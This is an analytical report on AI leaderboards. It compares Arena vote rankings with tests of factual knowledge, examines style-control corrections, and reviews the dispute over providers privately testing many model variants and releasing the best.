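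Li found that thinking helped much less. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, it raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, and it did not help in 12 of the pairs. The two results are compatible. Calderon and colleagues took their facts from Wikipedia, which companies tend to favour as training text, and they counted a model as not knowing a fact if it failed any one of four questions. Many of Li's hardest questions concern facts that a model may never have stored, and thinking can't retrieve a fact that isn't stored.

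Calderon and colleagues report that scaling up a model increases what it stores but doesn't necessarily improve its recall. Two models of equal size can therefore differ in how much they can tell a user. Voters see only what a model recalls, so size is a looser guide to the knowledge they see than to the knowledge the model stores.

### Knowledge and votes compared

In June 2026, many of the leading models had both an Arena score and a result on Li's questions. *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament in which language models set questions for one another and, for comparison, lists the Arena scores of ten models on June 10. Li tested all of them except Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives each model's accuracy on Li's questions overall, in the third tier (which includes the date of the Battle of Hastings) and in the much more obscure sixth tier. Where Chen and colleagues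 ran a model with reasoning and Li tested a thinking version, the table uses the thinking version.

| Model | Arena score | Accuracy on Li's questions | Third tier | Sixth tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1498 | 75.1% | 99% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1492 | 69.8% | 99% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1487 | 85.6% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1474 | 82.6% | 98% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1471 | 70.0% | 96% | 22% |
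| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1457 | 77.3% | 97% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1435 | 68.0% | 98% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1434 | 73.0% | 99% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1433 | 76.8% | 98% | 50% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unfair advantage, because the sixth tier consists of questions that it had already answered correctly. Li thinks this inflates the scores of the whole Gemini 3 family. Outside that family, GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy by more than five points but ranked only fifth of the ten models on Arena. Claude Opus 4.7 was second on Arena, although it answered fewer of Li's questions than DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was ninth.

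Across all nine models, the rank correlation between Arena score and accuracy is 0.12. The next table adds the result without the Gemini models and without the Claude models. It also includes results for MMLU-Pro, using scores that Chen and colleagues collected, and for the share of complete answers in Pan and colleagues' study. The last column gives the size of correlation, in either direction, that two unrelated rankings of that many models would reach less than 5% of the time.

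| Test compared with Arena | Models | Rank correlation | Needed to rule out chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions, all matches | 9 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Li's questions, without Gemini | 7 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Li's questions, without Claude | 6 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| MMLU-Pro | 6 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Pan and colleagues' questions | 5 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

None of these correlations passes the test. For the seven models without Gemini, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval at roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are consistent with a fairly strong positive link, no link or a negative one. The correlation is also sensitive to small choices. It drops to 0.04 if the seven-model comparison uses Li's non-thinking results for every model, which lowers DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 77% to 60%. All nine models are also within 65 Arena points of one another, and such a narrow range would weaken the correlation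 even if the link were real.

The two single-tier columns suggest why voters might not notice differences in knowledge. All nine models answered at least 96% of the third-tier questions correctly, but in the sixth tier, the models outside the Gemini family ranged from 22% to 70%. A visitor who asks about a famous battle will get the right date from any of them. The models differ on facts such as the founding year of a small Indonesian university, which few people ask about or could check without looking it up.

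An older pair of OpenAI models shows the same pattern. In the May 2024 scores Ni and colleagues used, GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by 31 Arena points, equivalent to winning 54% of their battles. But on Li's questions, GPT-4o scored 65.4% and GPT-4-Turbo scored 72.2%. Li may have tested different versions from the ones people voted on.

Arena score can be compared directly with model size only when the maker publishes the number of parameters. In the June list, only the two DeepSeek models meet that condition. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than five times V4 Flash's 284 billion. It led by 23 Arena points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of battles between the two. One pair can't establish a general rate, but it shows that a large difference in size can come with only a small difference in votes.

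### Models that decline when unsure

The scores of the Claude models on Li's questions are hard to interpret, because the scoring treats "I don't know" and a wrong answer alike, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Suppose two models can each answer 60% of the questions reliably and recall the answers to another 20% only vaguely, so that their guesses on those would be right half the time. If one model guesses and the other declines, they score 70% and 60%. Li's formula would then make the model that guesses look more than four times as large as the other, although both have stored the same facts. The questions about computer scientists, which make up 43% of the three hardest tiers, even include an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person.

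This seems to have affected Claude models a good deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's questions, while its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the fifth-tier questions, and Sonnet 4 declined 85%. Li thinks most of the drop in score came from Sonnet 4 declining more readily. That is plausible, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. On the three hardest tiers, Claude models had an average hallucination rate of 11%, compared with 98% for GPT-4.1.

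Estimates of model size depend on whether wrong answers are penalised. With no penalty, GPT-4.1 is estimated to have 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7 (without thinking) 538 billion. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer puts both at 1.2 trillion. Scoring without a penalty favours models that guess, while the penalty favours models that decline to answer when unsure. A fairer test of knowledge would require every model to give its best guess.

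Smith and colleagues told models to give ten references and no commentary, and only one of 912 combinations of model and topic ended in a refusal. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.85. On Arena, Opus 4.6 was 41 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model with better recall ranked lower in this case, and refusals were too rare to explain the mismatch.

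Even so, the result may be specific to scholarly references. On Pan and colleagues' questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave complete answers 32% of the time and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 44%. Opus 4.8 also beat GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3, two Chinese models that had outscored it on Li's questions. This would be expected if Li's scoring understates what Claude models know, but Pan and colleagues ran these three models with reasoning, and Li's results for them are without it.

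If Claude models score well below what they know because they decline to answer questions, the true correlation between knowledge and votes is stronger than 0.12 or 0.21. The correlation of 0.77 without the Claude models fits this explanation, as does the 0.90 on Pan and colleagues' questions, where none of the five matched models is a Claude. But leaving out the models that fit a pattern worst will improve almost any correlation, and the reason for leaving out the Claude models was proposed after the result was known. Testing all of Arena's leading models with a prompt that forces an answer would give better evidence.

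### A small model that ranked above a large one

Gemma 3 27B, a dense model that Google released in March 2025, is a clearer case. Google reported at the launch that early Arena votes put it above DeepSeek V3, a mixture-of-experts model with about 25 times as many parameters (671 billion). On Li's questions, Gemma scored 46.5% and DeepSeek V3 68.8%. Li's formula predicts a gap of 22 points between models of these sizes, almost exactly the 22.3 points observed. There is little sign that either model declined questions it could have answered, because doing so would have put its score well below the formula's prediction for its size, and both scores are close to the prediction.

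Voters may have had good reasons to prefer Gemma. It was newer, and most prompts don't call for obscure facts. DeepSeek V3 also uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the two models do roughly similar amounts of computation per word, which may matter more for reasoning and writing than the total number of parameters. But the gap in knowledge extended to facts that some people would want. In the fourth tier, which includes the year that a state park in Massachusetts was founded, DeepSeek V3 answered 89% of questions correctly and Gemma 36%. Anyone who relied on the Arena ranking to choose a model for such questions, without web search, would have picked the one that got most of them wrong.

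## Whether correcting for style makes a ranking a better measure

A model that knows less can outrank one that knows more if voters like the way it writes. Leaderboards try to remove this advantage with style control, which estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and subtracts that effect from the scores. Arena introduced it in August 2024 and made it the default view in May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. The correction changes some models' ranks a lot, but there is little evidence that the corrected ranking better reflects what models can do.

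### How the correction works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) presented the method as an answer to two puzzles: why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high, and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience of it suggested. It adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model, one for length and three for Markdown, the markup that chat sites turn into lists, headers and bold text. If a and b are the Arena scores of models A and B, then

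log-odds that A wins = (a − b)/174 + 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headers + 0.019 × bold

Each style term measures the difference between the two answers as a share of their total:

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The software then rescales each difference so that one unit is one standard deviation across all battles. A length coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has 28% higher odds of winning, which raises its chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%.

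The software estimates the four coefficients and all the scores together. Since every model has its own score, the coefficients depend on how results change when a model writes more or less than usual. If a model wins more often in the battles where its answer is unusually long, the length coefficient goes up.

Suppose A's answers typically have 600 tokens, six list items, three headers and nine bold phrases, while B's have 300 tokens, two list items, one header and three bold phrases. As a fraction of the two models' combined total, the difference is 300/900, or 0.33, for length and 0.5 for each of the other three features. If each of these differences equals one standard deviation, the style terms add up to 0.323, which is worth 56 Arena points, 43 of them from length. If A wins 64% of its battles with B, its uncorrected lead is 100 points. Style control attributes 56 of those points to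 presentation, which reduces A's lead to 44.

In August 2024 the correction mostly hurt small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers:

| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |

### Choosing what to correct for

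A model's corrected rank depends on which style features the correction includes. Correcting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while correcting for Markdown alone moved it to 8th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji count and five levels of sentiment. In August 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and the search leaderboard went back to showing uncorrected scores by default.

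The coefficients also vary between groups of voters. In the first round of voting for *RSI Arena*, list items had a larger coefficient (0.29) than length (0.17). In the second round, the coefficient for length rose to 0.39, and bold text, which had mattered in the first, had no detectable effect. The rounds had about 800 and 1,100 votes, so some of the difference is noise.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for loading time as well as length and Markdown. Its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but a slow model may in fact have done more reasoning. Correcting for loading time alone dropped the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th. If the extra reasoning had improved its answers, the correction penalised it for that improvement.

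The Markdown correction is easier to defend for OpenAI's o3. OpenAI's API often returned o3's answers without Markdown, and Scale AI used them unchanged. The votes on o3 therefore partly reflected missing formatting that a developer could have added with one line of instructions. Correcting for formatting raised o3 from 9th to 5th.

### The French votes

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested a broader correction on Compar:IA, the French government's leaderboard, where Zilinskas works. They ranked 116 models using 137,293 votes in French that named a winner. Because some users kept chatting after voting, the researchers measured only the text on the screen when they voted.

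The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than the competing answer. All figures control for which model wrote the answer. The last column covers the 127,092 battles that had every measurement.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
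| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

An 11% rise in the odds turns an even contest into a 52.6% win rate, and a 16.8% rise turns it into 53.9%. The figures for formatting shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together, with long answers usually having more bold text and more lists. The estimated effect of each feature therefore depends on which others are in the equation.

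Varied vocabulary is the share of different words in a moving 50-word window. Unlike most of the formatting features, it is almost unrelated to length. It may reflect more than style, since an answer that uses many precise terms for its subject would also score highly. Leaving out capitalised words, a rough way to exclude names, lowered the figure only to 13.3%.

Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. In the full analysis, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when the user voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% after two or more. The figure for varied vocabulary fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%, which could be chance. Voters may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of what each model can do. But users decided whether to continue, and only 11% of battles went past one exchange, so the longer conversations may have involved different kinds of users or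 prompts.

Correcting for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3, which is more concise, rose 43. The public leaderboard, which corrects for length and formatting by default, showed equally large jumps on July 27, 2026. Turning on the correction moved Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th and GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st.

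The correction changes models' scores much less than their ranks, because many models have such similar scores that a modest change moves them past dozens of others. After a correction for formatting alone, the new scores had a linear correlation of 0.985 with the uncorrected ones and favoured a different winner in only 5.3% of battles.

### Agreement with outside benchmarks

Many people would find a ranking more believable if GPT-5.3 came first than if it came 47th. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this belief comes from other evaluations and prior expectations, so it can't validate the correction. They therefore compared three versions of the French ranking with benchmarks that don't use votes. The broadest of these was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The last column gives the 95% interval for how much controlling for formatting changes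 the rank correlation.

| Benchmark | Models | Uncorrected | Formatting only | Formatting, length and language | Change from formatting control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.079 to +0.054 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.063 to +0.035 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.223 to 0.000 |
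| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.485 to +0.097 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.367 to +0.209 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.149 to +0.073 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.314 to +0.199 |

Correcting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but every interval for the change includes zero. The seven falls are much weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because the benchmarks share many of the same models and test overlapping skills. The intervals for the two largest comparisons do rule out a big improvement. On the Epoch index, formatting control could plausibly have raised the correlation by about 0.05 at most. The fuller correction gave a lower correlation, 0.635, though the interval for that change also just includes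 zero.

*RSI Arena* produced a similar result with ten models. Style control narrowed the range of their scores from 365 points to 208, but the rank correlation with progress on benchmarks fell only from 0.73 to 0.72.

The French comparison doesn't show whether the biggest jumps were improvements, because neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium had a matching entry in the Epoch index. Two Gemini models did, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 155 and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring 140, but French voters ranked Flash 5th and Pro 15th. Correcting for style moved them to 12th and 27th, so the weaker model stayed ahead and the gap between them grew from 10 places to 15.

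None of these benchmarks isolates stored knowledge, and there is little reason to expect style control to make a ranking a better measure of it. The correction treats a true answer and a false one identically if they have the same length and layout. The four style features Arena originally corrected for also leave out confident wording, which made errors harder to notice in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. Arena's combined ranking addresses accuracy more directly, by adding a measure of it instead of subtracting a measure of style.

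### Bias or quality

People who favour the correction think that presentation sways voters regardless of what an answer says, so a model gains undeserved votes by adding bold text, and style control corrects for this. Opponents think that better models write clearer and more complete answers, which tend to be longer and better organised, so style control removes some of the quality that the ranking should measure. When LMSYS introduced the method, it gave the example that explaining a reasoning problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better.

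Ordinary votes can't show whether correcting for style makes a ranking a better measure. Imagine 100 battles in which one answer is much longer than the other, and the longer one wins 60. The answers might be equally good, with some voters choosing the longer one because of its length. Or voters might ignore length, and the longer answer might be more complete in 60 battles and worse in 40. The votes are the same in both cases, so the software estimates the same coefficient and makes the same deduction. That deduction removes a bias if length swayed the voters, but it penalises a model for giving fuller answers if completeness did.

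Liu (2026) used about 98,000 Arena battles to test whether style predicts winners only because stronger models have a particular style. If so, style should stop predicting winners when the two models are equally strong. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, predictions from style alone scored 65.6% across all battles and 58.5% when the models' overall win rates were within five points of each other. Liu concludes that formatting decides close contests.

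That conclusion goes too far. Fradkin and colleagues found that accuracy varies far more among one model's answers than between models, so the better-formatted answer in a close contest could also be the better answer. The weight on word count in Liu's analysis also fell by 76% in close contests, so much of the apparent preference for long answers may come from stronger models writing more.

Measuring quality directly helps, but only for the kinds of quality measured. Fradkin and colleagues found that longer answers won more often even at equal accuracy. This may partly reflect a bias toward length, but an accurate answer can still be incomplete, so some of the preference may be for useful detail. They also found that voters preferred models with higher benchmark scores, and that this link weakened by about half after controlling for the characteristics of the answers. More capable models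 seem to win some of their votes because of how they answer, so correcting for style may remove part of that advantage.

People also differ in whether they want longer answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. For these people at least, length seems to be a matter of preference and not just a source of error. Style control uses one average coefficient for everyone, although Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 9% of voters prefer shorter answers and 46% dislike emojis.

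### Experiments that hold the content fixed

An experiment could separate the two readings by changing the presentation but not the words. A leaderboard could take one model's answers, remove the bold formatting from a random half, and match both halves against the same opponents. The difference in win rate would then estimate the effect of the bold formatting.

Suppose this experiment found that bold text raised the odds of winning by 4%, compared with 11% in the French votes. Most of the 11% would then come from better answers that happened to use more bold, and a correction should deduct only the 4%. If bold had no effect, correcting for it would remove only differences in quality. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and Markdown. Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment in September 2026.

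Researchers have run smaller versions with paid raters. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. They used 100 questions from Arena to test length, lists and jargon, and other questions to test flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair of answers. In one pair, both answers gave the same three benefits of exercise, one in a sentence and the other as a numbered list.

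Reward models, which companies train to predict human preferences, chose the lists close to 90% of the time, and people chose them about as often. But across all five features, people's choices had a slightly negative average correlation (−0.12) with the exaggerated feature. Since the correlation for lists was positive, the average for the other four must have been below −0.12. This suggests that readers like visible organisation but don't generally reward padding, jargon, flattery or vagueness when the content stays roughly the same.

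*Generative UI* (2026) also found a preference for formatted answers. Its raters preferred Markdown to plain text 81.1% of the time on 92 prompts from Arena, though the two versions may also have differed in wording.

These percentages probably exaggerate how much formatting matters in an ordinary battle. When two answers say the same thing, readers have little else to judge by, so even a mild preference for lists can decide nearly every vote. In the human preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, the answers also differed in content, and when only one had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. A leaderboard trial would need to compare the altered answers with answers that differ in content, as in a normal battle, to produce a number that style control could use.

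Length is harder to test because extra words nearly always add content. When Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened an answer about exercise, the new version also included advice to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses a better design with two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, the longer answer elaborates without adding facts. In the second, the shorter answer is a truncated, less complete version of the longer one. Someone who cares only about content should favor the longer answer only in the second kind of pair. Three language models acting as judges chose the complete answer over the truncated one 88% to 100% of the time, but they also leaned toward the padded answers. The test included no human judges, so it offers a method for studying voters but no evidence about them.

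Even a clean experiment would not settle whether to correct for formatting, because formatting can affect votes by making an answer more useful. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they had read. A voter may therefore be right to prefer an answer with its main points in bold. A ranking of usefulness should then keep the effect of bold text, while a ranking meant to indicate knowledge should remove it.

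A further, practical argument for the correction is that a company can add bold text and lists without improving anything else about a model. Removing the reward for doing so may be worthwhile even if the corrected ranking misses some real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the corrected and uncorrected rankings, so that readers can see how much a model's rank depends on presentation.

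## How private testing and choosing the best variant affect scores

A provider can test how much bold text or how warm a tone voters like by entering several private variants of a model on Arena, comparing their scores, and releasing the winner. Once a variant has enough votes, Arena gives the provider the result privately and removes the variant. Arena ranks only publicly available models, so nobody outside sees how the rejected variants scored.

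Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that this practice distorts the ranking. Eight of the 13 authors work at Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena also ranks, which they acknowledge. The researchers had noticed that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in few battles. When they asked Arena about it in November 2024, they learned that some providers were testing several variants at once. Their stake in the ranking is a reason to check their numbers, some of which need correcting. Arena, which also has a stake, published a point-by-point reply.

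### Counting the private variants

Arena leaves private variants out of the data it releases, so Singh and colleagues had to find them on the site. From January to March 2025, their script entered 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked both models "Who are you?" Arena's filter discards such battles, and the script voted only for ties as a further precaution. If a code-named model consistently answered that Meta had trained it, the researchers counted it as Meta's.

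The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and seven from Amazon. Cohere had four, which it had entered for this study, and no other outside provider had more than two. Academic labs had none. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that read images. The researchers could not identify who made 14 more code-named models.

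Models do not always correctly report who made them. Some of Arena's own experimental systems, for example, answered that they were ChatGPT. The evidence is convincing for a variant called "kronus", which answered 73 times that it was Llama and that Meta had trained it. It is weaker for seven of the 27 variants attributed to Meta, all called "unicorn-engine" plus a number. Each of these was identified from between one and four answers, and the answers that the paper quotes name Llama without saying who trained this version. Anyone can download Llama and build on it, as Nvidia had done for two variants in the same data. Without these seven, Meta would still have 20 variants, twice as many as Google.

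These counts show how many variants each provider could choose from, but not how much anyone gained, because Singh and colleagues never saw the private scores. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reported that companies like OpenAI and Google frequently manipulate the ranking. That claim goes well beyond this evidence. The script found only two private variants from OpenAI, for example.

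### Unequal sampling and quiet retirement

The same battles showed how often Arena used each model. One Google model appeared in 34% of the battles the script entered on the model's busiest day, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reached the same share the day after its release. The highest daily share was 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3% for Reka, a small startup.

Comparing each provider's highest day exaggerates the gap, because the daily samples were small and a provider with 25 models in the data has many more chances of an unusually high day than a provider with one. But chance alone can't produce a figure like 34%. If a model's true share were 10%, its share in a sample of 150 battles would typically be off by only 2.5 percentage points. Arena doesn't deny the inequality, and replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. Under the policy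 LMArena (2025) issued that May, new models had a sampling weight of 5 until they had 3,000 votes, top-ten models had a weight of 3, and most others had a weight of 1.

Extra battles narrow a model's confidence interval but, given Arena's reweighting, should not raise its score. The provider benefits more from the extra data, which shows it more of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues ran a fine-tuning experiment to test how much such data helps. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena objected that a figure of 8.8% for open models left out Llama and Google's Gemma, and it put the true share at 40.9%. The two sides' figures nearly agree when they cover the same categories of model. The revised preprint gives 8.9% for models with fully open-source licences, or 38.6% with the open-weight models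 included.

Singh and colleagues also accuse Arena of retiring models without telling anyone. They counted a model as retired if it averaged ten battles or fewer between March 3 and April 23, 2025. By this test, Arena had silently retired 205 of 243 public models, while its code listed only 47 as retired. But the paper's breakdown by licence implies that 205 was the total number of inactive models, and that Arena had officially listed about 38 of them. That leaves about 167 silent retirements, which is still most of the leaderboard. Nearly 90% of open models were inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

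Retirement can distort scores if the prompts change after a model leaves. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian but left early would have missed battles that suited it. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect with four invented models and two types of prompt. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% on the second. When they retired D halfway through, as the second type was becoming more common, the final ranking changed. The rankings of real models seldom reverse this sharply between types of prompt, so the simulation shows how the distortion arises but doesn't measure its size on Arena.

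### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a provider enters two identical variants, both with a true score of 1400. Each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, so it typically misses the true score by about that much. One variant will score higher by luck, and the provider will keep it.

The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. Over many repetitions, the errors cancel out and the two scores average 1400. The gap has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, is 0.80 times that, or 11.3 points. Half of this is 5.6, so the score the provider keeps is about six points too high on average.

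More variants make the excess larger. If Φ(x) is the probability that one standardised error falls below x, the probability that all N do is Φ(x)^N. The average of the largest error is then

excess = σ × ∫ x N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N − 1) dx

where σ is the standard error and φ is the bell curve itself. With a standard error of 10 points, this gives:

| Identical variants | Average excess of the best score |
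|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

The first few variants add the most points. Testing ten variants instead of one adds 15 points, and testing 50 adds only seven more. The excess is proportional to the standard error, so four times as many votes per variant would halve every figure in the table.

Singh and colleagues prove that the best of several noisy scores is too high on average. They estimate the excess with the approximation σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard error of each score and N is the number of variants. After 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6.3 points, so the approximation gives an excess of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants. It overestimates the excess for numbers like these, and the full formula gives 14.3. Arena's own simulation of the same case gave about 11. Part of the remaining difference probably comes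 from ties, which make scores less noisy than the formula assumes. With the usual share of ties, 14.3 would fall to about 12.

So the two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone differ by only a few points. Arena calls the effect minimal, and an 11-point lead does correspond to winning only 51.6% of battles. But 11 points can decide which model comes first. In the June 2026 list from Chen and colleagues, first and third place were 11 points apart.

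### Luck fades, but a real advantage doesn't

Voters keep judging a model after its release, and the luck that raised its earlier score should not carry over to the new votes. If Arena pools old and new votes, the excess shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. An 11-point excess from 3,000 votes falls to 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1.1 after 27,000. Arena is right that the effect of luck disappears with time, but it is largest on launch day, when the provider announces the rank.

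Variants in real testing are seldom identical. A company may have trained them on different data or with different settings, so voters may truly like some better than others. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues estimate the gain at about 56 points and note that it never disappears, however many votes come in. The full formula gives 47. About 43 of those points are a real advantage with voters, and only four are luck that fresh votes would remove, because the variation between the variants is much larger than the noise in their scores.

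Singh and colleagues consider the 43 points part of an inflated score. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, objects that this mixes up two effects, and that helping providers choose their best model is part of a benchmark's job. As a measure of what voters like, the score is correct, because the released model would keep winning those battles.

But the ranking is less informative about the companies that built the models. Suppose provider A's variants average 1400 and provider B's average 1420, both with the same 20-point spread. B releases one variant without testing it on Arena, while A tests 27 and releases the best. On average, A's model will have a true score of about 1438 and rank above B's even after millions of votes. A reader could easily conclude that A builds better models, but A ranks higher only because it had more chances to find a variant voters preferred.

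A score chosen this way is even weaker evidence of factual knowledge. Variants that differ mainly in their final training may have nearly the same stored knowledge but differ in length, layout and tone, all of which affect votes. If so, picking the best of 27 selects mostly for style. Arena argues that any sizeable boost has to come from substantial improvements to the model, but that follows only if being better liked counts as an improvement.

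### How large a gain the simulations and live tests support

The gain depends mainly on how much a provider's variants really differ, which the paper's simulation had to assume. *Feedback on Figure 7* objected that the original version drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width and did not use the Bradley-Terry model. The revised preprint is inconsistent. Its summary box still gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while its main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. By the formula above, the first figure requires a spread of 65 points between variants, and the second requires 27.

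Neither number is in the abstract of the final version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, or in the text of the slides that Singh and colleagues presented there. The 50-point figure better reflects what their simulation found, and the 100-point figure looks like a leftover from the earlier draft.

Singh and colleagues also ran two live tests in March 2025, using Cohere models that read images. In the first, they entered the same model twice without telling Arena. In the second, they entered two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different benchmarks.

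| Test | Lower score | Higher score | Ranked models in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B, two identical copies | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 4 |
| Aya-Vision-32B, two different variants | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 9 |

Arena replied to the first test that the intervals overlap, so the scores are not substantially different. That is correct, and it also follows from the argument about luck. With intervals this wide, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about 27% of the time. A provider that kept the 1069 and discarded the 1052 would have scored a little over eight points above the average of the two without changing the model. The intervals suggest that each copy received only about 1,000 votes, and the gap would usually be smaller with 3,000.

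The intervals in the second test also overlap slightly, but this doesn't rule out a real difference. Two equally good models would differ by 38 points or more only about 3% of the time by chance. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 72 points, which is consistent with the 27-point spread used in the revised simulation, but also with much smaller and larger spreads. One pair of variants from one company can't show how much Meta's or Google's variants differed, though those companies and Arena have the scores that would.

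### Who knew, and who could take part

Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few providers. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 1, 2024. A policy page by LMSYS (2024) carries that date, and on April 30 of that year Willison (2024) quoted its rule that providers could test unreleased models anonymously, so the practice was public knowledge by then.

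The policy was less clear about whether providers could test many variants at once. In its reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers could do this, which suggests that the existing one did not. A company could have read the rule that Willison quoted without realising that a competitor might enter 27 versions and keep one.

Arena also said that any provider could enter as many variants as it liked, as long as the site had capacity, and that large labs entered more because they developed more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Some of these were Cohere's entries for the study, and the researchers said the company had never tested privately before. Access may well have been open to anyone who asked, but this helped only providers who knew to ask and had enough variants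 to make it worthwhile.

### What changed afterwards

Singh and colleagues revised several points in Arena's favour. The main text now gives a smaller simulated gain and describes a simulation that uses the Bradley-Terry model. The live scores now have the confidence intervals that Arena had complained were missing. The authors also added a calculation that treats identical and different variants separately, and they accept that the excess for identical variants disappears as votes accumulate. They kept their findings on private testing, sampling and retirement, and repeated all three at NeurIPS. The final abstract no longer names Meta and refers only to "one provider" that tested 27 variants before releasing a model that took second place.

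Arena changed its rules within weeks. The table compares the policy LMArena issued on May 27, 2025 with *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the Arena policy in force in late October 2026.

| Rule | May 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing several variants | Open to all providers, within the site's capacity | The same |
| Withdrawing a variant | Allowed | Allowed |
| Votes needed for a ranking | 3,000, or fewer if the interval is narrow enough | At least 1,000, typically more |
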